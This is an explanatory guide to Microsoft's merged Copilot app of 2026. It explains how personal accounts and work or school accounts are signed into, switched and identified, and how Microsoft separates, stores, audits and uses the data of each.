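# Personal and work or school accounts in Microsoft's merged Copilot app

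## The two Copilot apps, the two kinds of account and the merger

Copilot is Microsoft's AI assistant, a chat program that answers questions, drafts text and makes images. Until the summer of 2026, Microsoft offered it through two separate apps. The Copilot app for consumers (here called the old consumer app) was for private use. The Microsoft 365 Copilot app (the old Microsoft 365 app) connected the assistant to Word, Excel, Outlook and the company's other office software, mainly for people at work or in education. In August 2026, Microsoft began merging them into a single app, the Microsoft Copilot app (the Copilot app). It accepts a personal account, an account issued by an employer or school, or both, and Microsoft promises that data does not flow between the two accounts.

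### Accounts, tenants and Copilot Chat

Suppose Ruth keeps the books at a building firm and also pays for a Microsoft 365 subscription at home. She has two accounts. The first is a personal account, which she opened herself with a private email address and which holds her home subscription and household files. Microsoft's documents call this a Microsoft account, or MSA, and some people sign in to theirs with Google or Apple credentials.

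Her second account, from the firm, is a work or school account. An organisation issues and controls this kind of account through Entra ID, Microsoft's identity system for organisations, so technical documents call it an "Entra account". The firm's accounts, data and settings make up its tenant, the firm's own section of Microsoft's cloud. Ruth's work account is part of that tenant, but her personal account is not, even when she uses both on the same laptop.

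Copilot Chat is the assistant's chat function. Many plans for work and school accounts include it at no extra cost. In May 2026, Microsoft's guide for administrators, *Manage Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat*, listed these plans, including Business Basic, Standard and Premium, the large-company plans E3 and E5, and the education plans A1, A3 and A5. Copilot Chat bases its answers on the web. With a separate paid licence, the assistant can also draw on the organisation's own data. Ruth's firm has Business Standard without that licence, so she has only Copilot Chat at work.

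According to Microsoft's support page on the merger, personal accounts without a subscription now get chat in the Copilot app too, within usage limits, and a subscription like Ruth's raises those limits.

### What the old apps did and who could sign in

Office Watch, a website about Microsoft's office software, described the old consumer app as a standalone chat app for any Windows user, with image creation, voice and some Windows integration. The site recommended a personal account but said it was optional. Microsoft, as quoted by Office Watch, called the app an "AI companion for everyday life" for users with a free or paid personal account.

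The administrator guide of May 2026, three months before the merger, still stated that the consumer app "does not work for commercial users authenticating with a Microsoft Entra account", so Ruth could not have signed in there with her work address. The guide directed people like her to the old Microsoft 365 app, to a web address for work chat, or to the versions of Copilot Chat inside the Edge browser, Outlook and Teams.

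The Microsoft 365 app began as the Office app, a launcher for documents and programs. The name "Microsoft 365 Copilot" began to appear on 15 January 2025, according to Microsoft's support page on the change. A 2025 Microsoft overview called it a productivity app "for work or school" and listed search, chat and agents (programs that carry out tasks for the user) among its features.

That description left out some of the app's users. The support page on the 2025 renaming covered people with a work account, a personal account or both, and the app already had an account switcher, a menu for changing between accounts. Ruth could therefore have kept both her accounts in the old Microsoft 365 app well before August 2026, but she could not have used her work account in the consumer app.

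In effect, the merger kept the old Microsoft 365 Copilot app under a shorter name and moved the consumer app's users into it. In its notice to administrators, Microsoft (2026) described the change as a new name, icon and web address for the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. It added that the app's identifier in Entra would stay the same, so existing policies would keep working. Consumer users, by contrast, will be moved to an updated app along with their chats, according to the support page.

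### Why people mixed them up

Most of the confusion came from the names. Before 2025, "Microsoft Copilot" was the name of both the chat service for personal accounts and the one for work accounts. In December 2024, Microsoft told administrators that it would rename the work version to Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat and the Microsoft 365 app to Microsoft 365 Copilot, to "simplify the user experience" (Microsoft, 2024). The change gave work chat its own name, but it also put a second app with "Copilot" in its name on computers that already had one. Windows Latest's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reported that Windows 11 users wondered how the two apps differed, and Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* (2026) shows their nearly identical icons side by side on a taskbar.

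The paid licence was also called Microsoft 365 Copilot. Ruth did not have this licence, but she used Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. By the end of October 2026, Microsoft had dropped the "365" on its help pages and was using the names Microsoft Copilot Chat and Microsoft Copilot licence, but the app and the licence still share a name.

Microsoft also went back and forth on web addresses. In August 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that it would redirect users of copilot.cloud.microsoft to m365.cloud.microsoft, because two entry points had "created customer confusion". A year later it announced a redirect in the opposite direction. The administrator guide of May 2026 gave both addresses for work chat, in different places.

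Some PCs have had a Copilot key on the keyboard since 2024. The guide recommended that organisations remap it to open the Microsoft 365 app, because the consumer app was no use to someone with only a work account.

### The rollout, as planned and as it happened

Microsoft confirmed in May 2026 that it was working on a combined Copilot app. In early July, PYMNTS's *Microsoft Merges Enterprise and Consumer Copilot Apps* (2026) reported a plan to join the two existing apps and drop unwanted features. Microsoft formally notified administrators on 13 August, in notice MC1454108 in the Message Center, where it announces service changes.

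That day Herrera (2026) reported in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps* that the change was starting with a small subset of users. Bishop (2026) also described a gradual transition beginning that week in *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps*. Office Watch put the start slightly earlier, in the first days of August, among a small group of Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unreleased versions of Windows.

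Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout*, published before Microsoft revised the timetable, still gives the original version. The dates for testing the desktop app come from another notice, MC1457084, which itelio's *Microsoft Copilot app* reproduces. The table lists the plans alongside the evidence that they were carried out.

| Stage | Date Microsoft gave | Evidence that it happened |
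|---|---|---|
| Phone and web apps, worldwide | From mid-August 2026 | Windows Central reported the start on 13 August, in waves |
| First moves of consumer accounts | From 18 August | A planned date; no report fixes the actual day |
| Test version for selected Windows and Mac devices | From 18 August | A planned date |
| Redirect to the new web address, first group | Late August, then early September | Not working on 2 September; probably done by October |
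| Redirect, remaining users | Late September, then early November | No confirmation |
| Windows and Mac apps, worldwide | From mid-September | Windows app renamed; completion date unclear |

The redirect, the stage that was delayed, is meant to send anyone who types the old address, m365.cloud.microsoft, to copilot.cloud.microsoft automatically. On 21 August Microsoft postponed the first wave from late August to early September to give customers time to prepare. When Office Watch tried the old address for an article published on 2 September, it did not yet redirect, although the new address already worked when entered directly.

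A second notice, MC1462915, then set the schedule. In its version of 8 October, Microsoft (2026) divided organisations by whether their networks let users reach the new address. Users with access would be redirected in early September and the rest in early November, although an earlier paragraph of the same notice still gives October for organisations that had blocked the address. The notice uses the future tense for both waves, but it describes the November group as users "who had not been redirected in early September", which only makes sense if others had been. The first wave therefore very probably took place, but the notice gives only a plan for the second. By 17 November the "Open Copilot" link on Microsoft's website led to the new address. This shows where Microsoft wants visitors to go, but it is weak evidence about organisations that had been blocking the address.

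The evidence for the desktop apps is better, though still incomplete. Microsoft's support page on the old renaming now states that the app "is now called the Microsoft Copilot app" on the web, on phones and on Windows. On 25 September, *Microsoft Introduces Unified Copilot Desktop App With Code and Autopilot Features* (Giret, 2026) reported the launch of a new desktop app. So a merged Windows app exists and has the new name. Neither source gives a date by which every Windows and Mac computer had received it, and someone who still finds the old icon in December 2026 may be using a computer that has not updated.

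### The redesign of September and November

Giret's report also covered a redesign of the Copilot app, which Microsoft presented on 25 September and the press had for months called the "super app". *Microsoft Shows Off Its New Copilot 'Super App'* (Foley, 2026) describes a tabbed screen with several modes. Home is the starting page, Code builds small apps and dashboards, and Autopilot is an agent that works on its own once the user has given it a name, a role and a goal.

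Very little of this reached ordinary users immediately. Millward (2026), in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul*, reported that Home would come first to Frontier, Microsoft's early-access programme, within weeks, that Code would follow there at the end of September, and that Autopilot would start in a private test. Home became generally available on 17 November, at Microsoft's Ignite conference. Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, described it as bringing together Chat and Cowork, Copilot's tool for delegating longer tasks. Code was due to follow in the coming weeks, and Autopilot was only beginning to reach Frontier customers.

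It is unclear whether Ruth's personal account received Home that day. Spataro was writing for organisations, about employees and the policies on which AI models they may use, so "generally available" does not necessarily include home users. Personal accounts are part of the wider plan, however. *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents* (Herrera, 2026) reported that the redesigned app has a free version, that its full range needs a Microsoft subscription or a workplace licence, and that both individuals and companies will pay by usage for the most autonomous functions. Code was due to reach some home subscribers through the test programme later in the year. For now, it is safest to assume that Ruth may see different screens under her two accounts and that this alone does not indicate a fault.

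### Why Microsoft merged the apps

Microsoft says on its support page that it is merging the apps to create a "simpler, more cohesive experience for everyone". In its August notice, it adds that Copilot is following other Microsoft 365 apps, which already handle personal and work accounts in one program. This reasoning is plausible given the history of the names, but Microsoft gave much the same reason for the January 2025 renaming, which contributed to the confusion.

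Reporters linked the merger to competition. Herrera wrote in August that Microsoft wanted to compete better with OpenAI and Anthropic while growing its business with companies, and in September that it also wanted to keep newer AI products from displacing its profitable office software. Foley wrote that people have less reason to turn to a rival when chat, longer tasks and coding are all in one place.

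Office Watch, which is openly critical of Microsoft, pointed to sales. In April 2026, organisations were paying for 20 million Microsoft 365 Copilot seats, and by July the number was above 30 million. That was still only about 7 percent of the more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats that they pay for. Office Watch also compared Copilot's paid seats with about 1.2 billion monthly users for ChatGPT and just over a billion for Google's Gemini. That comparison is weak because the user counts include people who pay nothing. The 7 percent figure is more informative because it measures Copilot against Microsoft's own customers, most of whom have not bought the licence.

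Office Watch went further and alleged a "hidden agenda" of cutting costs and getting more money from customers, partly by retiring consumer features and moving Copilot files into users' OneDrive storage. Microsoft confirms both changes on its support page but doesn't give cost as the reason. It also says free users who reach a limit can pay for more or come back later, so the merged app does show a subscription offer to many people who used to chat in a separate program.

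## Signing in, checking which account is active and switching

The Copilot app can hold several accounts, but only one is active at a time. The active account determines which chats Ruth sees and which licence or subscription she is using. Microsoft explains in its privacy guidance that it also determines which terms cover what she types. Because Ruth now uses the same window for home and work, she has to know which account is active before she starts.

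### Signing in for the first time

On a computer, Ruth can open the installed app or go to copilot.cloud.microsoft in a browser. Microsoft says that on a phone, users of the old consumer app must download the updated one, while the old Microsoft 365 app either updates automatically or needs a manual update.

To use her personal account, Ruth enters its email address and completes the usual checks, or she signs in through Google or Apple. Windows Latest's *Bing sign-in now accepts Google or Apple accounts* (2026) shows Bing's sign-in page in July, with "Continue with Google" and "Continue with Apple" buttons below the field for an email address or phone number. The Google button led to Google's account picker, which named Microsoft Copilot rather than Bing as the service to sign in to.

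Either button still leads to a personal Microsoft account. According to Microsoft's August notice to administrators, *MC1454108* (2026), the option applies only where an organisation allows personal accounts in the app.

People could also use the buttons to create a second account by mistake. When Microsoft tested them on the Teams website in 2025, it told administrators that people could use them to "sign in or sign up", according to *Microsoft Teams on the web*, itelio's copy of the notice. If Ruth opened her Microsoft account with one address and then chooses a Google account with another, she could end up in a new, empty personal account without her subscription. Microsoft also warned that work users might see the buttons, although it meant them for personal accounts.

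Ruth therefore signs in to her work account by typing the address the building firm gave her, without using either button. She then follows the firm's sign-in procedure, which might ask for a password and then a code from her phone.

To add the second account in the app, she clicks her profile in the navigation pane (the menu down the side of the screen) to open the account switcher, then chooses to sign in with another account. If she used both accounts in the old Microsoft 365 app, they may already be there. A later section covers adding a personal account inside Word or Excel, which is a separate procedure with a different purpose.

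### When both accounts have the same email address

Some people have used a work or university address to open a personal Microsoft account. The address then belongs to two accounts with separate contents, and Microsoft cannot tell from the address alone which one the person wants to use.

Western Kentucky University (WKU) describes on its help pages what happens when the same email address is used for both a personal and a work or school account. The sign-in screen shows the message "this email is used with more than one account from Microsoft" and offers a choice between "Work or school account" and "Personal account". Users can no longer open a personal account with a WKU address, but accounts opened before that change still exist, so long-standing staff can still see the prompt.

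Choosing the right option is enough for that sign-in, but the same question can come back. A more lasting solution is to give the personal account a different address. Microsoft's *Which account do you want to use?* directs users to "Manage how you sign in" in their personal account, where they can add another address and select "Make primary". WKU's instructions also include removing the university address from the personal account. The two accounts can't be merged, but people can use them side by side.

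### Which account opens first on a work computer

Suppose the firm has connected Ruth's Windows laptop to its Entra ID, so she signs in to Windows with her work account. Microsoft does not promise in its merger notices that the Copilot app will always open with that account, and it gives no rule there for a laptop where she has also added her personal account.

The closest thing to a rule about which account the app will choose dates from before the merger. On new Windows 11 PCs with a Copilot key, setting up the computer with a work account made the key open Copilot inside the old Microsoft 365 app. That rule only determined which app opened, so Ruth should check which account is active each time she opens the merged app.

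### Switching accounts

On the web and on a Windows or Mac computer, switching works like this:

1. Send or save any unfinished prompt.
2. Click the profile at the bottom left of the navigation pane.
3. Choose the other account, signing in again if necessary.
4. Wait for the app to reload, then check the profile again.

On a phone, the switcher is also in the navigation pane. Ruth opens the pane, taps her profile and chooses the account. The redesign Foley described may have moved menus since August. Microsoft also warns that phone screens may not match its instructions while the new Home page is still rolling out.

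The reload in step 4 surprised people who knew Microsoft Teams, the company's program for meetings and workplace chat. Teams opened a second window for the other account, so both stayed on screen, Adam Fowler wrote in *Microsoft says use Tenant Restrictions to block personal Copilot access*, an August 2026 post on his IT blog. Copilot instead unloaded the current account completely and reloaded with the one he had selected.

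Tobias Asböck, a systems engineer, saw the same thing on Windows that month. He reported in Topedia Blog's *How to deploy the new Copilot desktop app to pilot users* that switching from a work to a personal account restarted the new desktop app. These are two people's tests of early versions, but their results agree. Microsoft has not announced a Teams-style second window.

Ruth's work chat therefore disappears from the screen when she switches to her personal account. Her saved work chats stay with the work account and should be there when she switches back. Neither Fowler nor Asböck reports what happens to a half-written prompt or an answer that Copilot is still producing, so it would be unwise to switch before either is finished.

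### Using two accounts side by side

Ruth needs a browser to see both accounts at once. Office Watch recommended Copilot on the web because people can open different Microsoft accounts in separate browser windows. The article gave the old consumer address, copilot.microsoft.com, but Microsoft plans to redirect web users to the updated version. The newer copilot.cloud.microsoft is the better bookmark, and Fowler found that it opens personal Copilot too.

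Ordinary windows in the same browser profile share cookies, the small files in which a browser stores sign-ins, so switching accounts in one window can affect the other. Each profile has its own cookies, so Ruth could create one profile in Edge called "Firm" and another called "Home", sign in to one account in each and give the profiles different colours.

TechRepublic's *How to easily switch accounts for Microsoft 365*, written well before the merger, lists other browsers and private windows as further ways to keep accounts apart. A private window is fine for a quick question, but the browser discards its cookies when the window is closed, so the user must sign in again next time. The article favored the account switcher because it made these workarounds unnecessary for many people. That is still true for someone who changes accounts once or twice a day, but anyone who goes back and forth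 all morning will probably find two profiles less trouble than repeated reloads.

### How to tell which account is active

Microsoft has added two signs to the Copilot app and kept an older one. An organisation can add a fourth.

| Sign | Which account it indicates | Where it appears | Who turns it on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background colour | One colour for personal accounts, another for work or school accounts | Web and desktop; apparently also phones | Automatic |
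| "Work" label | Work or school | Under the user's profile in the navigation pane, on web and desktop only | Automatic |
| Green shield | Work or school | On screen while a work or school account is active | Automatic |
| Branded footer | Work or school | Bottom of the chat screen on web and desktop, and in Teams | A global administrator |

The colour is the easiest sign to spot, but Microsoft's August notice doesn't name the two colours, so Ruth has to learn them from her own screen. The notice limits the "Work" label to the web and desktop apps but doesn't seem to limit the colour that way, so the table includes phones with some caution. A teacher would presumably see "Work" too, since the notice mentions no separate "School" label.

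Asböck found that both the new Windows app and the web version showed the account type and its licence at the lower left of the screen. This can help when Ruth has the right account but is missing a feature.

The green shield predates the merger. It stands for enterprise data protection, Microsoft's commitments for material used under a work or school account. A later section explains these commitments.

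The fourth sign, the branded footer, puts the organisation's logo at the bottom of the chat screen. Microsoft's *MC1238432* (2026) describes the footer, which is off by default. To turn it on, an administrator opens the organisation's default theme in the Microsoft 365 admin center, checks that it contains a logo, and selects the footer option on the Copilot Chat tab. The logo can appear alone or after the words "Approved by", "Provided by" or "Managed by". Everyone in the organisation gets the same footer.

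Phone users may not see their organization's logo in the Copilot Chat footer. Asböck found the footer in Copilot Chat and Teams but not in the mobile app (*Add your organization's logo to the Copilot Chat footer*, Topedia Blog, 23 October 2026). Microsoft's notice is tagged for Android and iOS, which suggests that the footer also appears on phones, but the tags are only a general list of platforms. Asböck's account is later and describes the finished feature.

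He added that only global administrators, who have the highest level of control over a tenant, can turn the footer on, and that a change can take a few hours to appear. During the rollout, some users saw the logo for a few hours and found it gone the next day. Microsoft then turned the footer on by default, but turned it off a day later. Ruth therefore can't infer from a missing logo that she has left her work account, though seeing the logo is good evidence that she is in it.

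### Sign-in and switching faults

There is little reporting on faults since August. Fowler mentioned "a few bugs around account management" without describing them, so there is no fix to recommend. The problems below have clearer symptoms.

Microsoft tells users who are already signed in to connect to the internet and restart the app if it still has its old name or lacks the new colours. On Windows, the version number in the app's settings shows more reliably than its appearance whether the new program is installed, because Asböck found that the new program looked the same as the old one. The new program was version 152 in August, and later updates will presumably have higher numbers.

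Signing in with a personal account on a work computer may lead to an endless loop of sign-in windows or a vague error. This often means that an administrator has blocked personal accounts, in which case retrying the password will not help. In Topedia Blog's *Restricting the new Copilot desktop app with Entra ID Tenant Restrictions*, Asböck describes escaping the loop by closing a window hidden behind the app. When that failed, he quit the app from the taskbar, reopened it and switched to a permitted account.

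Copilot can also seem to be missing from an account with a paid subscription. In *Copilot not work*, a post on Microsoft's user forum on 3 September, bertalan (2026) described this happening after one subscription expired and another began on the same account. Word and Excel worked, but Copilot did not. Another user suggested signing out completely, signing back in with the account that had bought the subscription, and checking its subscriptions page. This advice was a guess about that case, but it is a sensible first test for anyone with several accounts, because signing in with the wrong one would cause similar symptoms.

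The "Stay signed in?" prompt can return even after someone has ticked the box to stop it. Office Watch's *Stop Microsoft’s “Stay signed in?” prompt coming back* (2026) explains that the browser keeps the answer in a cookie, not in the Microsoft account. Clearing cookies, changing browsers or moving to another computer loses it. Someone who wants to stay signed in can keep using one browser profile and stop it from deleting Microsoft's cookies.

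Three older cases may still be useful, although they concern the apps before the merger:

- **Android app stuck on "looking for accounts".** In *cant log in to microsoft 365 copilot*, a forum thread from April 2026, an adviser suggested removing the Microsoft account in the phone's settings, adding it again and restarting the phone.
- **Switching has no effect.** PS83Tech (2024), in *New copilot app can't switch from work to personal account*, reported that the old consumer app would not leave the work account. A reply recommended deleting Copilot's cookies in Edge.
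- **Error 0x80190001 with one personal account but not another.** Resetting the app had not helped the person who asked about this in *cant sign into windows copilot with another msa*. An AI-generated reply suggested looking for a fault in the second account's own sign-in settings, which is reasonable but unproven.

### An example with three accounts

Suppose Ruth also keeps the books for a local charity, which has given her a work account. She now has three accounts on her home laptop: her personal one, the building firm's and the charity's. She wants Copilot to summarise a spreadsheet of the charity's donors.

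She looks first at the lower left of the app and sees "Work". She also sees the green shield and the background colour she knows from work. These signs rule out her personal account, but she can't tell from them whether she is signed in for the firm or for the charity, because the colour depends on the type of account and both organisations' accounts get the same label and shield.

She therefore opens the account switcher, reads the active account's full email address and sees that it is the firm's. She selects the charity's address, waits for the app to reload and opens the switcher again to check that the account has changed. In Asböck's tests, the desktop app did switch between two work accounts. On one of the firm's laptops, she might instead have seen a message that access was blocked, because an employer can also restrict other organisations' accounts.

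If the charity has turned on its branded footer, she can also check for its logo. Her phone would show neither the label nor, if Asböck is right, the logo, so the address in the switcher matters even more there. Once the address is correct, she starts a new chat and attaches the spreadsheet. She checks the address before choosing the file because she can attach a spreadsheet saved on her laptop whichever account is active.

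## What Microsoft keeps apart and how protection differs between the accounts

What happens to the spreadsheet after Ruth attaches it depends on which account she uses. Microsoft promises to keep the contents of personal accounts separate from those of work or school accounts, but it treats them differently. For example, an employer's administrators can search work chats, while Microsoft can use personal chats to choose advertising.

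### What the commitment covers

Microsoft makes the broadest version of the promise on its support page about the merger, which describes work and personal use as "separated by design" and adds that data does not flow between them. In its August notice to administrators, Microsoft specifies that data entered under a personal account does not flow into the work or school side, and vice versa. If Ruth asks about her mortgage at home, the firm's Copilot should never draw on that question, and her personal Copilot should not draw on what she asks about the payroll at work.

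The notice covers only data that someone has "entered". The support page also uses the word "data" without that limit. Neither document lists the types of data it means, so it is unclear whether the promise covers technical records, such as a crash report from an app with both accounts signed in.

The promise covers types of account, so it doesn't separate Ruth's account at the firm from her account at the charity. Microsoft made an older commitment that does, promising "data isolation between tenants" in its guide to enterprise data protection, written before the merger. However, people who used both old apps with one personal account will find their chats and content combined in a single collection.

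The table gives short answers for the merged app.

| Question | Personal account | Work or school account |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms? | Microsoft, in its consumer agreements | Microsoft and the organisation, by contract |
| Where is the material? | Files in the user's own OneDrive; chats in the personal account | In the organisation's part of Microsoft's cloud |
| What can Copilot draw on? | Chats, memories, connected mail and files, activity in Bing, Edge and MSN | Prompts, attached files, chats and the web; with the paid licence, also work content |
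| Who can see the chats? | The user, and Microsoft's staff or contractors in some cases | The user and the organisation's administrators |
| Do chats train foundation models? | No | No |
| Can chats influence advertising? | Yes, with some choices | Microsoft promises to use the data only as the organisation instructs |

### The terms behind each account

When Ruth uses Copilot at work, Microsoft's contract with her firm applies. It includes the Data Protection Addendum, which sets out how Microsoft may handle a customer's data, and the Product Terms, the general conditions for its business services. Microsoft calls the controls and commitments under these two documents "enterprise data protection". These controls and commitments give prompts and responses the same contractual protection as the firm's emails in Exchange and its shared files in SharePoint.

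Under the addendum, the firm is the controller and Microsoft is the processor. In European data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf. Microsoft promises to use the firm's data only as the firm instructs. Ruth therefore has to take questions about her work data to the firm. Microsoft's November Privacy Statement (2026) also directs people with work accounts to their organisation's administrator. If the statement conflicts with the organisation's contract, the contract prevails.

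Enterprise data protection also includes encryption and support for audits. The firm's existing permissions, retention rules and sensitivity labels apply to Copilot. Sensitivity labels can mark a file as confidential, for example, and restrict its use. The controls depend on the subscription, so a large company on E5 may have search and audit tools that Ruth's firm lacks on Business Standard. Agents can have their own terms, which Microsoft advises organisations to check.

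Web searches are an exception to this contract. When a work prompt needs current information, Copilot turns the prompt into a query of a few words, removes the identifiers for the user and the tenant, and sends it to Bing. Microsoft then acts as an independent controller under its Services Agreement and Privacy Statement, the same documents that cover consumers. It promises not to share these queries with advertisers or use them to train its foundation language models. However, neither its commitment to keep customers' data within the EU nor its support for HIPAA, the US law on health records, covers these queries.

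Suppose Ruth asks at work whether a client has gone bankrupt. Bing will probably receive the client's name in the query, but it shouldn't receive hers or her firm's. Consumer terms can therefore apply to a small part of a work chat. This doesn't break the promise about data flow, because none of the data goes into her personal account.

At home, Ruth deals with Microsoft directly. On its help page for personal accounts in the merged app, Microsoft says that the Services Agreement and the Copilot Terms of Use apply, and it refers to the Privacy Statement for how it uses personal data. The Terms of Use that took effect on 24 October 2025 exclude "Microsoft 365 Copilot apps" unless an app specifically adopts them (Microsoft, 2025). The merged app is a renamed Microsoft 365 Copilot app, so the exclusion could seem to cover it, but according to the help page the terms do apply to personal accounts.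 Microsoft (2026) also clarified which versions of Copilot the Services Agreement covers, in changes that took effect on 30 September.

These consumer terms give Microsoft much more freedom. Microsoft doesn't claim to own what Ruth types or what Copilot produces for her, but she lets it copy, edit, distribute and publicly display this material to run and improve Copilot. Microsoft says the Privacy Statement and Ruth's privacy settings limit some of these uses. She must use Copilot only for her own personal purposes and promise that she has all the rights to what she shares, which she probably couldn't promise about the firm's accounts.

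Under the Terms, Copilot is also "for entertainment purposes only," and users should not rely on it for important advice. This wording is odd for an app that Microsoft now advertises for documents and spreadsheets. It predates the merger, but Microsoft still applies the Terms to personal accounts in the new app.

### Where chats and files are stored, and for how long

Moving files from the old consumer app into users' OneDrive storage also affects how long Microsoft keeps them. In its questions and answers about the old app, Microsoft said it would store an uploaded file for up to 18 months and then delete it automatically. In OneDrive, Microsoft keeps a document until the user deletes it, according to its Privacy Statement. A bank statement that Ruth once uploaded for a single question could stay there for years unless she removes it.

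Microsoft gives no fixed retention period for personal chats in the merged app in its guide to privacy controls. It keeps them so that users can return to them "at any time". In its Privacy Statement, Microsoft lists general criteria for how long it keeps data, such as the data's purpose and sensitivity, and warns that actual periods vary. The old 18-month limit may no longer apply.

Ruth can delete one personal chat from the list in the app by choosing "More" and then "Delete". To delete or export everything, she has to use the privacy dashboard, a website for managing the data in a Microsoft account.

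The firm decides how long to keep work chats. Its administrators can set a retention policy in Microsoft Purview, a set of tools for managing and protecting data. According to an older Microsoft guide to Copilot's data and privacy, users can also delete their own history through the My Account website. But Ruth may not always be able to erase the firm's copy, because the firm may need to preserve records for an audit or a court case.

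Copilot also saves memories about the people who use it. For work accounts, Microsoft keeps these in a hidden folder in the person's Exchange mailbox, under the same security and compliance rules as other mailbox data. They stay with the firm's account even when they concern Ruth's own habits and preferences.

### What Copilot can read when it answers

With a personal account, Copilot can use the prompt, the user's location and language, earlier chats and any saved memories, although it personalises from chat history only in some markets. Ruth can connect her email, calendar and cloud storage, and Copilot can also use her activity in Bing, Edge and the news site MSN. For Copilot in Word or Excel at home, Microsoft promises to use a file's contents only when the user asks Copilot to do something with the file.

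At work, Ruth's Copilot Chat can use only the web and whatever she types or attaches. If her director has the paid licence, Copilot can also search work content for him or her through Microsoft Graph, the service that connects an organisation's mail, files, meetings and chats. Copilot follows existing permissions, so it should find only what the director could already open, but that would include a salary file the firm had accidentally shared with everyone.

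Under the promise about data flow, personal Copilot can't search the firm's SharePoint just because Ruth has added both accounts to the app. She can still move data between them herself, for example by pasting an email from one account into the other. A separate feature, covered in a later section, also lets a personal subscription work on some documents opened with a work account.

Microsoft lets some users import their Edge data into the Copilot app, including cookies, browsing history, passwords and payment details. The option is currently available only in the United States, for both personal and work accounts. Someone who uses one Edge profile for everything could import home browsing into the app while signed in for work. Microsoft doesn't explain in its description how the promise about data flow would apply to that import. Keeping separate browser profiles for home and work is a sensible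 precaution here too.

### Work Insights

In October 2026, Microsoft added a feature called Work Insights to work Copilot to help it learn more about its users. The feature draws on a person's Teams chats, Outlook emails, meeting transcripts, job profile and use of Microsoft 365. It can also use data from connectors, which link Copilot to other systems (Topedia Blog, *Microsoft Copilot now uses work content for Enhanced Personalization*, 2026).

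Copilot could already search the director's emails to answer a particular question. With Work Insights, it can also draw conclusions from them and use those conclusions later. For example, after months of messages about a new school building, it might treat that project as the director's main concern when asked to plan the week.

Work Insights belongs to a group of features called Enhanced Personalization. The group also includes Copilot memory, which learns from chats, job profiles and users' own instructions, and suggestions of Copilot features that suit a person's role and experience. Microsoft had been adding to this group for some time. According to Microsoft's *MC1158329* (2025), a notice it later updated, work Copilot began using chat history for personalisation in a public preview planned for November 2025, with general release planned for mid-September 2026.

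Work Insights is on by default, but only for people with the paid licence, whom Topedia Blog calls "Copilot Premium" users. Ruth is a "Copilot Basic" user at work. Copilot can personalise her answers too, but without using her work emails or Teams chats.

The director can check what Copilot has learned by asking "What do you know about me" and can tell it to forget a detail. To turn personalisation off, the director opens Settings from the gear icon at the bottom left and chooses Personalization. An administrator can turn it off for everyone or for a chosen group, but can't switch off Work Insights alone. The administrator's change takes a few hours to take effect, and users can't override it.

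Turning personalisation off doesn't stop Copilot from reading work content. When Topedia Blog tested this, Copilot still used work data to answer a question about the user, but didn't use its saved memory. An organisation that wants to stop Copilot from reading certain files needs to change its permissions or data protection rules.

This significantly changes how Copilot uses private messages at work. Microsoft says it doesn't share the results with other users or draw on personal accounts to produce them. A private matter the director discussed in a work email could still shape later answers, because that email is part of the work account.

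### Who can see the history

Ruth's firm can see much of what she does in work Copilot. Microsoft logs her prompts, Copilot's responses and the Bing queries her prompts trigger, and an administrator can view these logs with Microsoft's search and audit tools. Bing receives each query without Ruth's name, but the firm can still connect it to her through its records.

An audit might establish who used Copilot and when. A legal search looks for relevant content, such as when the firm has to hand over documents in a dispute with a client. Administrators can run this search with Purview or a tool called Content search. Microsoft warns more generally in its Privacy Statement that an organisation can access the contents of communications and files in the accounts it provides. Ruth should treat a work chat much like a work email, which her employer may have reason to read.

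The history in her personal account is outside the firm's tenant, so the firm's search tools don't cover it. She can view it in the app and on the privacy dashboard. Microsoft can still have people look at it. In the Terms of Use, Microsoft states that Copilot may involve both automated and human processing, and it tells users not to share anything they don't want the company to review. Microsoft can also disclose content from the account in response to valid legal process, such as a court order.

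Office Watch reported that, according to Microsoft, employers will not be able to see personal activity. That statement appears in neither the support page on the merger nor the August notice. It is reasonable to conclude that personal activity won't appear in an employer's Copilot records, but the employer may be able to see it in other ways.

According to its Privacy Statement, Microsoft shares some interaction and diagnostic data with organisations when a person uses a work account or a Microsoft product that an organisation provides. If Ruth's firm installed the Copilot app on her laptop, the second condition might apply even while she is using her personal account. Microsoft shares this data to help organisations manage their products, so the statement is weak evidence that the firm could receive her chats. It leaves open whether the firm could learn that she had used the app.

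The laptop is a bigger concern, because an employer can install monitoring software that works the same way whichever account is active. Depending on the product and its settings, it might record the websites Ruth visits, the text she copies or types, or images of her screen. Microsoft's separation of the accounts can't prevent this, because the software records the chat on the laptop, before a prompt reaches Microsoft or after the answer comes back.

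The Windows feature Recall, for example, saves snapshots of the screen so that users can search for things they have seen before. Some organisations had set it to exclude the old consumer app, but Microsoft warned in August that this setting would not carry over to the new app. Without a new filter, the snapshots could include personal chats that the old setting would have kept out, although Recall isn't designed for employers to monitor staff.

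Whether an employer may lawfully monitor personal use depends on the country and often on what the employer has told its staff. Ruth would do better to ask about her health or a new job on her own phone or computer, as long as the firm doesn't manage that device too.

### Training, personalisation and advertising

Microsoft says it does not use prompts, responses or the contents of files from either type of account in the merged app to train foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which Copilot runs. It states this for work and school accounts in its guide to Copilot Chat and for personal accounts in its guide to activity history. Microsoft may use feedback that users send about Copilot to improve the product, but not to train foundation models.

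This is an improvement for people who used the old consumer app, where Microsoft could use conversations for training unless the user opted out. Microsoft still describes the two opt-out controls, "Training on conversation activity" and "Training on voice conversations", for people who have the old app. They may want to check both, because the new promise applies only to the updated version.

Before the merger, Microsoft had made this promise to home users of Copilot inside Microsoft 365 apps, so it seems to have extended that rule to the former consumer app. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, compared the July and September versions of the Privacy Statement and found that Microsoft had also removed a sentence about training Copilot's models on conversations in some markets "unless you opt out".

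The current statement still has a general passage that allows Microsoft to use personal data to train AI models, including large language models. The promise in the activity guide, which this passage seems to contradict, is a better indication of what happens to Ruth's chats because it is specifically about the Copilot app, while the passage covers a huge range of products. However, the promise applies only to foundation models, so Microsoft could still use chats to train a smaller model that detects abuse, for example. Microsoft also uses personal conversations to fix faults and improve the service.

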